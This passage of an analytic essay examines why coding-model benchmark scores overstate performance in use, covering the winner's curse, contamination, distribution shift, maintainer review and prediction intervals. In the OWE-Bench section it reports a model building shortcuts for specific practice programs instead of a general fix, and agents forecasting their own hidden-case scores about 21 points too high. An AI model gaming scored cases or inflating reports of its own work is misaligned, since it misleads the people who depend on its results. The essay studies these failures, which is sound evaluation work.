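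Zhang and colleagues tested this on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with eleven open models, two search methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. In mathematics, the winning prompt's score averaged 3.1 points above their reference value with the first search method and 1.4 points above it with the second. In law, the differences were 1.9 and 1.0 points. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference.

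Most of that difference may not be due to the winner's curse. The reference value comes from a rule that picks a prompt at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a prompt that scores 0.1 higher is only about 10% more likely to be picked, and the choice from the shortlist is almost uniform. The winning prompt should outperform this rule even on new tasks.

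An appendix compares each method with a target for its own rule, and the winner's score is then only 0.22 points too high on average. This figure instead understates the winner's curse, because the comparison treats the observed results as the whole population of tasks. The winning prompt is therefore the best one, and its score can't be too high by luck. The 0.22 points measure only the loss from sometimes picking a worse prompt when the tasks change. The true winner's curse in these searches probably lies between the two sets of figures.

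In a simulation of 50 equally good prompts and 500 tasks, where the true values were known, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high. This is close to the 4.2 points that the formula for equal, uncorrelated models gives. The usual 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true value 49% of the time, while SIREN's interval contained it about 94% of the time.

SIREN's guarantee is conditional on the finished search, so it doesn't cover how much the outcome of another search might have differed. Zhang and colleagues reran one search ten times to check, but the results varied too much to show that SIREN's target and θ(B) agree to within a point. SIREN also can't correct a score if the developer has already used every task for tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a developer would have had to set aside some of the 500 tasks before starting to tune.

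### Training on the tasks themselves

All these forms of reuse pass information from the benchmark to the model through scores, which carry little information. Training on the tasks themselves can raise scores much more. Fregonara and colleagues trained their models directly on the test data to see how high scores could go. Every type of model reached at least 98.9%, including one that scored 59% on RTE when tuned without the test data. Choosing that model's settings by test score had added only 2.8 points.

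A language model can do this without anyone intending it. The faults in SWE-bench Verified and the programmers' fixes are public, so they can end up in the training data. OpenAI reported this kind of contamination.

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the tasks and passes all of those, and that its pass rate on new tasks of the same kind is p. If the memorised tasks are otherwise typical, its expected score is

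c + (1 − c) × p.

With c = 20% and p = 74%, the score is 79.2%, the same as the leaders'. The excess is 5.2 points, almost six times Xu and colleagues' correction for the winner's curse. (The 20% is invented for the example.)

No correction for selection can remove this excess, because such corrections remove only luck and the model passes the memorised tasks in every run. Those tasks appear in both halves of any split and in every resample, at about the same rate as in the full benchmark. Shrinkage doesn't help much either if the competing models were trained on the same repositories, since the group average is then too high as well. Contamination also violates the argument's premise of exchangeability, because knowing that a task was in the benchmark helps to predict whether the model will pass it.

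The reproduction test that Bertran and colleagues used to detect overfitting agents fails here too. It works only if the fresh agent has no access to the validation examples, and a language model that memorised them in training still has that access. Bertran and colleagues suggest testing instead on data collected after the model's training ended. For the company choosing a model, bugs that its own engineers fixed last month in private code would meet that condition.

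## Whether benchmark performance carries over to use

Besides being absent from the training data, bugs that a company's own engineers fixed last month have the advantage of being the kind of work the company does. A public benchmark tests a model on other people's work. Premise 5 assumes that this makes little difference.

### Three sources of error

When a company picks the top-scoring model, its score differs from its performance in use for three reasons:

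benchmark score − performance in use = selection error + reuse + distribution shift.

Selection error is the part of the top model's score that comes from luck with the benchmark's tasks, and reuse is the part that comes from tuning or training on them. Distribution shift is the model's true benchmark score minus its performance in use. It can arise because the company's tasks differ from the benchmark's, or because the company judges a fix by whether its engineers accept it rather than whether it passes the tests.

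Suppose a model has a true benchmark score of 78% and will succeed on 68% of the company's jobs. On 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of 1.85 points, so the typical error of the score as a forecast is √(1.85² + 10²), or 10.2 points. With 50,000 tasks of the same kind, the standard error falls to 0.19 points, but the typical error is still 10.0. The 95% interval narrows from ±3.6 to ±0.4 points, but it is still centered about ten points above the model's success rate on the company's jobs.

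Adding tasks to a benchmark also reduces selection error. Its effect on the error from reusing the benchmark depends on where the new tasks come from. New tasks dilute whatever a developer gained by tuning on the old ones, but if they come from the same public repositories, they may be in the training data too.

Validity theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, is about what has to be true before a test score can support a particular conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to machine learning and calls the assumptions that link a score to errors on unseen data "generalization conditions". Leaderboard results can't confirm that these conditions hold for the company's work, because they all come from the benchmark.

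### The same solutions on hidden cases

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much performance drops on new cases when the measure of success stays the same. The benchmark, from the company Mercor, has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database or reconstructing machine parts from drawings. An agent (a model that works through a long task with tools) has 4 to 18 hours for each task. It can develop its solution on a set of provided cases, and a separate program then scores the solution on hidden cases. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result, so the scores are not pass rates.

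Fourteen models attempted every task eight times. On the 21 tasks that allowed it, Cole and colleagues applied the same scoring rule to the provided cases as to the hidden ones. Scores were on average 18 points lower on the hidden cases, with a 95% interval of 16 to 19 points. The drop varied with the kind of cases the agents had been given:

| Provided cases | Tasks | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
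| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 |

The nine tasks in the top row involve no deliberate shift, so a drop mostly reflects reuse of the provided cases, on which the agents developed their solutions. On five of these tasks, including chess puzzles and the design of concrete buildings, the drop was at most 3.1 points. Two software tasks, with drops of 25 and 54 points, account for more than 80% of the row's total drop. In the task with the 25-point drop, which was to speed up a version of the programming language Python, GPT-6.1 Sol had built shortcuts for particular practice programs instead of improving the interpreter that runs them all.

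Two tasks also account for much of the average drop in the bottom row. In one, the agent has to develop a way to detect faults in machine bearings from their vibrations, and scores fell by 67 points on hidden cases from machines it has no data on. In the other, it has to develop a way to fill in the parts of satellite images that clouds have covered, and scores fell by 70 points on hidden cases from new regions. Without these two tasks, the average drop is 9 points for the row and 12 points overall. The 18-point drop therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes, so a company can't simply subtract 18 points from a score on another benchmark.

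The agents underestimated the drop. After each attempt, the same model read a log of its work and forecast its score on the hidden cases. These forecasts were on average 21 points too high, and the 80% intervals contained the actual score only 55% of the time. The models forecast a drop of 5.5 points between provided and hidden cases. About half the logs included a warning that the solution might not generalize, but the forecasts for those attempts were too high by just as much.

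More checking didn't help either. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues had new runs of the same models work on finished solutions for one more hour. They also told half the runs to check every change on the provided cases and keep the original solution if nothing did better. This instruction changed the average score on the hidden cases by −0.1 points, with an interval of −1.8 to 1.7. In 80 of the 92 runs that made a solution worse, the score on the provided cases held steady or rose. Checking gave the agents more evidence from the provided cases, which couldn't show how the hidden cases differed.

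Hidden cases still differ from field use because experts wrote them, a program scores them, and the aircraft flies only in a simulator. Cole and colleagues say that "simulated performance is not a substitute for real life". They also rejected tasks on which a leading agent already did well, so the scores are for unusually hard work.

### Passing the tests and passing review

By contrast, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed the measure of success. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) METR, a research organisation that studies what AI models can do, recruited four maintainers (programmers who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the benchmark's tasks without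 being told who or what had written them.

Maintainers can disagree about whether a fix is good, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged all of them years earlier. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it.

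That is about 27 times the 0.9-point correction that Xu and colleagues made for the winner's curse on the same benchmark, but the two figures come from different models, and the newest one METR studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had only one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, couldn't respond to the reviewer. Some rejections were for poor style, which METR thinks better prompting could often fix, but others were for code that didn't solve the problem or that broke other code.

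The difference also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A company whose engineers are as strict as pytest's maintainers would need a much larger correction than one with more lenient engineers.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI describes a task whose tests look for a function with a specific name that a valid fix doesn't need, so many valid fixes fail. METR had maintainers review failed fixes for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. In its sample, valid fixes that failed the tests came nowhere near offsetting invalid fixes that passed.

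### Dividing a drop among its assumptions

In practice, the tasks and the measure of success often change together. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, propose a way to separate the causes. They write the difference between performance in deployment and performance on the benchmark as a sum,

deployment performance − benchmark performance ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + …,

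with one term for each assumption that the benchmark makes about use. To estimate the terms, an analyst starts with the benchmark and relaxes one assumption at a time.

In one trial, members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. The models named the right condition 95% of the time on their own, but people using them did so only 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

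| Setting | Correct conditions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write a complete description in one message | 95% | |
| Users write the description in one message | 83% | 12 |
| Users have a conversation with the model | 64% | 19 |
| Users make the final decision | 34% | 30 |

The drop from 95% to 64% comes from two assumptions that Raman and colleagues call task assumptions. These can be tested with conversations alone, so a better benchmark could include realistic questions and longer exchanges. The remaining 30-point drop comes from outcome assumptions, which concern how people use the answers and can only be tested by observing people.

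The decomposition is approximate. Relaxing the assumptions in a different order could change the 12 and the 19, though not their total of 31. The 30 points are what the other steps left unexplained, so they include the effects of any unlisted causes. The size of the drop also depends on the measure of success. In the same trial, accuracy in choosing the right level of care, such as staying at home or going to hospital, fell from 56% to 44%, a drop of 12 points instead of 61.

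A company buying a coding model could make a similar list. Its engineers may describe bugs more vaguely than the reports in SWE-bench Verified do, they may work with the model over several rounds, and they decide which fixes to keep. METR's comparison estimates only the effect of deciding which fixes to keep. Working over several rounds could raise performance, so the terms needn't all have the same sign.

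### Evidence from models in use

In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro (a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified), compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment. It tracked 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of proposed changes that developers merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3).

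This is weaker evidence against the benchmark than the title suggests. The Fable 5 users were already merging about 93% of their changes before the model came out, so the share could rise by only about 7 points, and the interval includes a rise of more than half that size. In a sample of 2,019 changes, developers merging their own work accounted for 95% of the merges. A merge therefore mainly shows that a developer was satisfied with the result and doesn't show how much time the model saved.

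Five ordinary model upgrades gave a more precise estimate. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate among developers who switched changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2. The share of changes merged within an hour also didn't clearly increase, though it started at about 77% and had room to rise. The developers chose when to switch, so the comparison is not an experiment. Hua suggests that developers mostly give models work that the older ones could already do.

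Moving from the benchmark to everyday use may raise the success rate. Developers merged over 90% of the changes they made with models that scored 69% or 80% on the benchmark, because everyday work is easier than the benchmark's tasks and they were judging their own changes. The maintainers in METR's study judged other people's changes and accepted far fewer than passed the tests. One can't predict whether the success rate will rise or fall in use without knowing who will judge the work.

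In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's developers report testing 20 candidate models for Copilot, which suggests edits while a programmer types. They ran online experiments that assigned users at random, and looked for correlations between the models' benchmark scores and results such as the number of suggestions users accepted. None of the correlations they show was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But each correlation rests on at most ten experiments, so only a very strong one would have been significant.

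They also found that the software around a model can matter a great deal. With the same model, users dismissed 22% fewer suggestions once the editor stopped repeating ones they had already ignored. A benchmark that tests only the model can't predict this effect.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reviews 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and reports that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. Its cases show that such failures occur in several fields, but a collection of documented cases can't show how common they are.

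### Rankings can survive when scores do not

A shift that affects all models equally makes their predicted performance wrong but leaves their ranking unchanged. Rankings largely held on the new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found the same for MMLU, where replacing words in the questions lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points but hardly changed the order of the models. On two other benchmarks, rewording changed the order more.

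On OWE-Bench, the fourteen models' average scores on the provided cases and on the hidden cases had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Claude Fable 5.2 came first on both, even though its score was 14.5 points lower on the hidden cases.

The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks because the models' overall scores range from 1% to 55%, so most pairs are too far apart to swap ranks. The three models ranked just below Fable 5.2 scored within a point of one another on the hidden cases, and their order was different on the provided cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, about twice the typical drop. It would have ranked fifth instead of eighth on the provided cases.

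Averaging over 21 tasks also hides a lot of variation. The rank correlation on individual tasks ranged from 0.49 to 1.00, and that range is more relevant than the average to a company with one kind of work.

Cole and colleagues also tested whether scores on the provided cases could pick the best of one model's eight attempts at a task. On the hidden cases, a random attempt scored 25.8%, the attempt that did best on the provided cases scored 32.2%, and the best of the eight scored 38.0%. Choosing by the provided cases gained 6.4 points, about half of the possible gain. This method worked worst where scores fell the most. On the chess puzzles, where scores barely fell, it achieved 99% of the possible gain. On the bearing task it gained nothing, because every attempt had a perfect score on the provided cases.

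Whether a ranking carries over to use can also depend on the metric. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 AI tools that comment on proposed code changes. One ranking used 50 changes for which experts had listed the problems, and the other used what developers did after receiving the tools' comments in real projects. For precision, the share of a tool's comments that were useful, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69, with a wide interval of 0.12 to 0.94. For F1, which also penalises missed problems, the rankings did not agree. This may be because experts list every problem they can find, while developers fix only those they have time for.

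In METR's results, the ranking of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 may reverse when the maintainers judge the work instead of the tests. METR estimated how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. This was 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 35 for Opus 4 when judged by the tests, but 2 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 for Opus 4 when judged by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, but it also found that GPT-5's code quality, which the tests don't measure, was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

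The conditions of use can also reverse a ranking. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found that changing the prompt style reordered seven open models. On OWE-Bench, changing the time limit reversed the order of two models. With the full limit, typically eight hours, Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 44.2%. With an eighth of the time, Astra led by 27.6% to 22.1%. A company that needs results within an hour would do better with Astra, even though Fable 5.2 ranks higher on the full-time leaderboard.

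## Building a prediction interval for the chosen model

A company that has chosen a model still needs a prediction interval for planning, such as a range for how many of the next 100 bugs the model will fix. The example is a leader on SWE-bench Verified that scored 79.2% on 500 tasks. Xu and colleagues' resampling correction lowers that score to 78.3%. The interval first accounts only for luck on the benchmark, then widens with each further source of uncertainty. The inputs for the later steps are assumptions and are labeled as such.

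### From the benchmark score to the next 100 tasks

For a score of 78.3% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.783 × 0.217/500), or 1.84 points. This gives a 95% range for the true benchmark score of ±3.6 points, from 74.7% to 81.9%. The range is probably a little too wide, since the corrected score had a typical error of only 1.55 points in Xu and colleagues' simulations of a slightly smaller benchmark. NIST shows that a mixed model, which uses many models' results to estimate how hard each task is, can also narrow such a range, but it requires more assumptions.

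The forecast needs a probability distribution for the pass rate, and a beta distribution with parameters 391.5 and 108.5 is adequate. It treats the model as if it had passed 391.5 of 500 tasks, so its mean is the corrected pass rate of 78.3% and it keeps the precision of 500 tasks. This is a shortcut, because the correction comes from resampling and not from a prior.

Let μ be the mean of the beta distribution and N the sum of its parameters. The variance of the unknown pass rate θ is then μ(1 − μ)/(N + 1). If the company knew θ, the share of passes in a batch of n new tasks would still vary by luck, with variance θ(1 − θ)/n. The variance of the forecast is the average of this luck plus the variance of θ itself. The average of θ(1 − θ) is μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of θ, which comes to μ(1 − μ) × N/(N + 1). Adding the two parts gives the variance of the beta-binomial forecast:

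variance of the share passed = μ(1 − μ) × (N + n)/(n(N + 1)).

For 100 new tasks, the variance is 0.1699 × 600/(100 × 501), or 0.00203. The standard deviation is 4.5 points and the 95% interval is ±8.8 points, or roughly 69 to 87 passes. Luck on the 100 new tasks accounts for five sixths of the variance. The interval is ±18 points for a batch of 20 tasks and ±5.1 points for a batch of 500. It never gets narrower than the ±3.6 points for the true benchmark score.

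If the company has several kinds of work, each with its own benchmark, it can simulate the forecast instead. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to draw pass rates from the posterior, draw results from those rates, and combine the results into a weighted average.

### Tasks from a new repository

The margin of ±8.8 points applies to new tasks from the same 12 repositories in the same proportions. If all the company's tasks come from a single repository that is not in the benchmark, the correlation between tasks from the same repository adds uncertainty to both the benchmark score and the company's results. The following figures assume that this correlation is 0.034, Qiu's median.

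The benchmark's design effect of 5.4 raises the standard error of the estimated average to 4.3 points. The 100 new tasks also share a source, so they have their own design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.034, or 4.4. This raises the standard deviation due to luck on those tasks from 4.1 to 8.6 points. The combined standard deviation is 9.6 points, which gives an interval of ±19 points.

That interval depends heavily on the assumed correlation. Qiu's range for most submissions, 0.007 to 0.073, would give anything from ±12 to ±26 points.

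### A shift of uncertain size

The company's work may also differ from the benchmark in other ways. For example, its engineers may be stricter than the automated tests. Suppose the company thinks these differences are as likely to raise the success rate as to lower it, and describes the size of the shift by a standard deviation. If the shift is independent of the other errors, its variance adds to the variance of the pass rate. The table gives the 95% intervals for the next 100 tasks, all centred on 78.3%.

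| Assumed standard deviation of the shift (points) | Same 12 repositories | One new repository |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±8.8 | ±19 |
| 5 | ±13 | ±21 |
| 10 | ±21 | ±27 |

The shift in the last column should include only differences beyond the usual variation between repositories, such as a different standard of judgement. Otherwise the company counts the same uncertainty twice. The widest interval would extend past 100%, so a symmetric range no longer fits. Cutting it off at 100% is good enough for planning, and simulating from a beta distribution avoids the problem.

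Widening the interval doesn't correct a misplaced centre. If the company expects its success rate to be 10 points below the true benchmark score on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, its interval for tasks from the same repositories is 68.3% ± 14 points. A 24-point drop, like the one METR measured for older models, would put the success rate at about 54%, well below the lower end of 78.3% ± 13 points, which is about 65%.

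### Why the benchmark can't measure the shift

The benchmark results depend only on the model's true benchmark score. A model with a true score of 78% would produce the same kind of results whether it succeeds on 78% of the company's jobs (no shift) or 58%. So if the company's initial beliefs about the score and the shift are independent, the results won't change its belief about the shift, whether the benchmark has 500 tasks or 50,000.

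Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, prove a general version of this. If two candidates can have identical benchmark evidence but call for different decisions, no statistic computed from that evidence, including error bars and calibration measures, can always give the right decision. Mansouri and Arai also ran a simulation in which they built 95% intervals from quantities that a benchmark measured. The intervals contained 94.98% of new values of those quantities, but only 10.07% of values of a deployment quantity that the benchmark did not measure. They had designed the deployment quantity to depend partly on things the benchmark missed, so the 10.07% shows how badly such intervals can fail and isn't an estimate of their usual coverage.

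To estimate the shift, the company needs results from outside the benchmark. One source is its own history. Suppose it has chosen the top-scoring model six times before, and that each model's success rate on its first 100 jobs was on average 8 points below its published score, with a standard deviation of 7 points (these figures are invented). The forecast for the new model is then 79.2 − 8, or 71.2%. With so few pairs, the multiplier of 1.96 is too small, and the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom gives 2.57. The interval is

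±2.57 × 7 × √(1 + 1/6) ≈ ±19 points.

With 20 pairs and the same spread, the interval would be ±15. The calculation starts from the uncorrected 79.2% because the past differences already include the winner's curse. They also include luck on both the benchmark and the jobs, so the company doesn't need to add that luck separately if the batches are of similar size.

A company that doesn't want to assume a normal distribution can use the range from the smallest to the largest past difference. If the new difference is exchangeable with N past ones, it falls inside that range with a probability of at least (N − 1)/(N + 1). This lower bound is 80% with nine past differences, and reaching 95% takes 39. Neuhof and Benjamini use the same principle to predict a model's rank on a new dataset, but they also allow for uncertainty in the ranks on the old datasets.

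### What a small trial adds

Few companies have such a record, but most can try the model on some of their own tasks. A beta distribution makes it easy to update the prediction with the results. Before the trial, the variance V of the success rate in use is the variance from the benchmark plus the variance of the shift. A beta distribution with mean μ and variance V has parameters that add up to μ(1 − μ)/V − 1, and the benchmark result carries as much weight as results on that many of the company's own tasks.

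If the shift has a standard deviation of 5 points, the 500 benchmark tasks give about as much information as 59 of the company's own tasks. If the standard deviation is 10 points, they give about as much as 15, and a benchmark of unlimited size would give only as much as 16.

Suppose the company gives the model 50 typical bugs and it fixes 33, or 66%. Under the 10-point assumption, the company starts from about 12.1 passes in 15.4 tasks. Adding the 33 passes in 50 gives 45.1 in 65.4, or 68.9%. The same formula gives the interval for the next 100 tasks. The table assumes that the company's tasks are independent once its success rate is known.

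| Trial result | Forecast if the shift's standard deviation is 5 points | Forecast if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 78.3% ± 13 | 78.3% ± 21 |
| 33 of 50 | 72.7% ± 12 | 68.9% ± 14 |
| 132 of 200 | 68.8% ± 11 | 66.9% ± 11 |

The assumption about the shift still moves the interval's centre by almost 4 points after 50 tasks, but it has little effect after 200. By then, most of the interval's remaining width comes from chance variation in the next 100 jobs.

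For the trial to resemble later use, the company should draw the tasks at random from all its ordinary work, not from one part of its code, and have the usual engineers judge the results. If it runs the trial on several models and picks the best, the winning score will again tend to be too high because of the winner's curse. For five equally good models whose trial scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best result on 50 tasks would be about 5.5 points too high on average.

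The company doesn't have to fix the size of the trial in advance. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's score on a full benchmark from a subset of its tasks. The method adds one task at a time, updates the posterior and stops when the estimate has settled and the 95% credible interval is narrower than a chosen limit. Its prior uses earlier models' results, on the assumption that a new model will do about equally well on tasks that were equally hard for earlier models.

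A company could apply the same stopping rule to its own bugs. Under the 10-point assumption, and if the model's success rate is near 69%, the company would need about 66 tasks to estimate that rate to within 10 points and about 310 to estimate it to within 5.

### Repeated runs

The ±3.6 points for the true benchmark score already include the noise from a single run. An analyst who has run the model several times on the same tasks may want to measure that noise separately. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this. It treats each task as having its own unknown probabilities for a set of possible outcomes and uses a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The outcomes could be "accepted", "accepted after changes" and "rejected", with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.

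With only pass and fail and a flat prior, a task that the model passed in k of R runs gets an estimated pass rate of (k + 1)/(R + 2). The estimate for the benchmark is the average of these rates over all n tasks, and its standard deviation is

√(sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks/(R + 3))/n,

where p is each task's estimated pass rate. The formula is exact for any number of runs. Since it holds the tasks fixed, it leaves out the luck in their selection and can't replace the ±3.6.

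Hariri and colleagues prove that these estimates rank models in the same order as their plain averages, but the estimates can differ from those averages, especially with few runs. For a model that scores 79.2% in one run on 500 tasks, every passed task gets a pass rate of two thirds and every failed task a pass rate of one third, so the estimate is 59.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With the same average, ten runs would give an estimate of 74.3%, and 80 runs would give 78.5%.

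Using independent flat priors for 500 tasks amounts to near certainty that the average is close to 50%, even though a flat prior looks harmless for one task. A forecast should therefore use a prior that suits the benchmark. The method can use earlier results as prior data, for example from an older version of the same model, though Hariri and colleagues leave a full study of such priors to later work. A simpler option is to keep the plain average and use the formula only to roughly estimate the run-to-run noise.

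### Intervals tested on unseen scores

Two methods for predicting benchmark scores come with intervals that their developers tested on held-out scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores. It converts percentages to log-odds, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100%, then adds an overall level, an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark and a correction based on two hidden factors. Two factors are enough because they explain over 90% of the variation among models on shared benchmarks.

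Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the intervals on 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each. For each benchmark, they hid ten scores and gave BenchPress between 5 and 20 of the other models' scores on it, along with the scores on all the other benchmarks. They set the intervals' width from the errors on those other benchmarks.

| Known scores on the benchmark | Median error (points) | Coverage of 80% intervals | Median width (points) |
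|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 79.9% | 32.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

The coverage is almost exactly right at every stage, but with 20 known scores the typical 80% interval is still ±11.5 points, barely narrower than with 15. If the errors were normally distributed, that would correspond to a standard deviation of about 9 points. So an assumed shift of 10 points is not especially pessimistic for a company that knows little about how its work differs from the benchmark.

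The errors also have heavier tails than the normal distribution. In another experiment, the 95% intervals were 1.8 times as wide as the 80% ones, compared with 1.5 times for a normal distribution. The intervals of ±13 and ±21 in the example assume a normal shift, so they may be too narrow if large shifts are as common as these errors suggest.

Companies mostly want to know about new models, for which the evidence is weaker. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models using only data on models released earlier. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score of the new model to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, they counted known scores as predictions with zero error, so the median fell partly because more of the errors were zero. For a model with 21 scores, ten known scores make almost half the errors zero. They don't report interval coverage for this test.

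In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) use a method closer to a posterior predictive distribution. They assume that each family of models has a few hidden skills, such as mathematics or following instructions, which grow with model size and the amount of training data. To predict a score, they draw plausible values for the statistical model's parameters, then the family's skills from their posterior, and then a score from a beta distribution. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

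Cai and colleagues fitted this method to 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, withholding about ten models but keeping smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the withheld models' actual scores. Most of the intervals' width came from variation in scores that the skills don't explain, and little came from uncertainty about the parameters, so fitting the method to more models would not narrow them much. The intervals were widest for two benchmarks on which larger models were not reliably better.

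Both methods predict scores on other benchmarks, not performance in use. A company could adapt BenchPress by treating its own set of tasks as one more benchmark. If the company had already tested 5 to 20 earlier models on those tasks, it could predict a new model's score before running the model. Nobody appears to have tested this on a company's private work. The 80% coverage would hold only if the private tasks relate to the public benchmarks much as those benchmarks relate to one another.

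### Checking coverage

The only direct way to test an interval is to compare it with later results. The company should write down each forecast before the work starts, then count how many results fall inside their intervals. *Predictive Credit* (2026) reports one set of forecasts of machine-learning experiments in which the 80% intervals contained only 46 to 54% of the results. Giving the forecaster more information made the intervals about 21% wider without improving their coverage.

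A small number of forecasts can reveal only large errors. With 20 well-calibrated 95% intervals, there is a 7.5% chance that three or more miss the actual result. If the intervals really cover only 80% of results, there is about a one-in-five chance that two or fewer miss, so the problem might go unnoticed. Recording 80% intervals as well helps because more misses are expected, so too few or too many show up sooner.

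Coverage alone also rewards overly wide intervals, since an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the result. *QuantSightBench* (2026) therefore uses the interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. The score is the width of the interval plus, for a miss, 2/α times the distance from the result to the nearer end, where α is the allowed miss rate. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, each point outside adds as much to the score as 40 points of width. An interval of ±13 points scores 26 if it contains the result and 146 if the result is 3 points outside. An interval of ±21 points that contains the same result scores 42.

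The choice of test data matters as much as the measure. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared ways of making intervals for engineering predictions. When the test cases were a random part of the data, the intervals from one group of methods covered at least 94.6% of the results on every dataset. Coverage for the same methods fell to 48 to 75% on average when the test cases were far from the data used to set the intervals, and tuning the methods on the original data did not help.

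A company should therefore test its method on the same kinds of differences it will face in practice, using results from older models to predict those of newer ones and results on some repositories to predict those on others. Splitting the 500 tasks at random would test only the easiest part of the forecast.

It should also check coverage separately for the top scorers. Most models were not selected for a high score that was partly luck, so average coverage over all models can look right even when the intervals for top scorers fail, as they did for the winners in the simulated prompt search.

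### What a published top score should report

Most published scores lack the information for these calculations. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported results for the same measure, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. That threshold is far larger than the 0.9-point correction for the winner's curse.

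A benchmark's publisher could help most by releasing a table that shows whether each model passed or failed each task, with the task's source and date. Anyone could then correct the top score, estimate the design effect and look for a difference between old and new tasks. The publisher should also give the number of runs and whether the score is their average or the best of them.

The developer should report both the record of tested versions that Yang and Chen ask for and how it used the benchmark's tasks during development. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar recommendation in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators who adjust their prompts or marking rules should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

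NIST advises evaluators to state the kind of accuracy they are estimating and their assumptions. An evaluator could describe the leader in the example as follows. The model passed 79.2% of 500 tasks in one run, the highest score among 173 entries. Corrected for that selection, its estimated pass rate on new tasks from the same 12 repositories is 78.3%, with a 95% range of 74.7 to 81.9%. It should pass between 69 and 87 of the next 100 such tasks, if neither the model nor its developer had used the benchmark's tasks before the test.

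The publisher can't give an interval for performance in use, because the shift is different for every buyer. Mansouri and Arai suggest that a benchmark should at least specify the decision its score is meant to support and the further measurements needed to make it. For a company buying a coding model, the most important measurement would be the model's success rate at fixing a sample of the company's own bugs.
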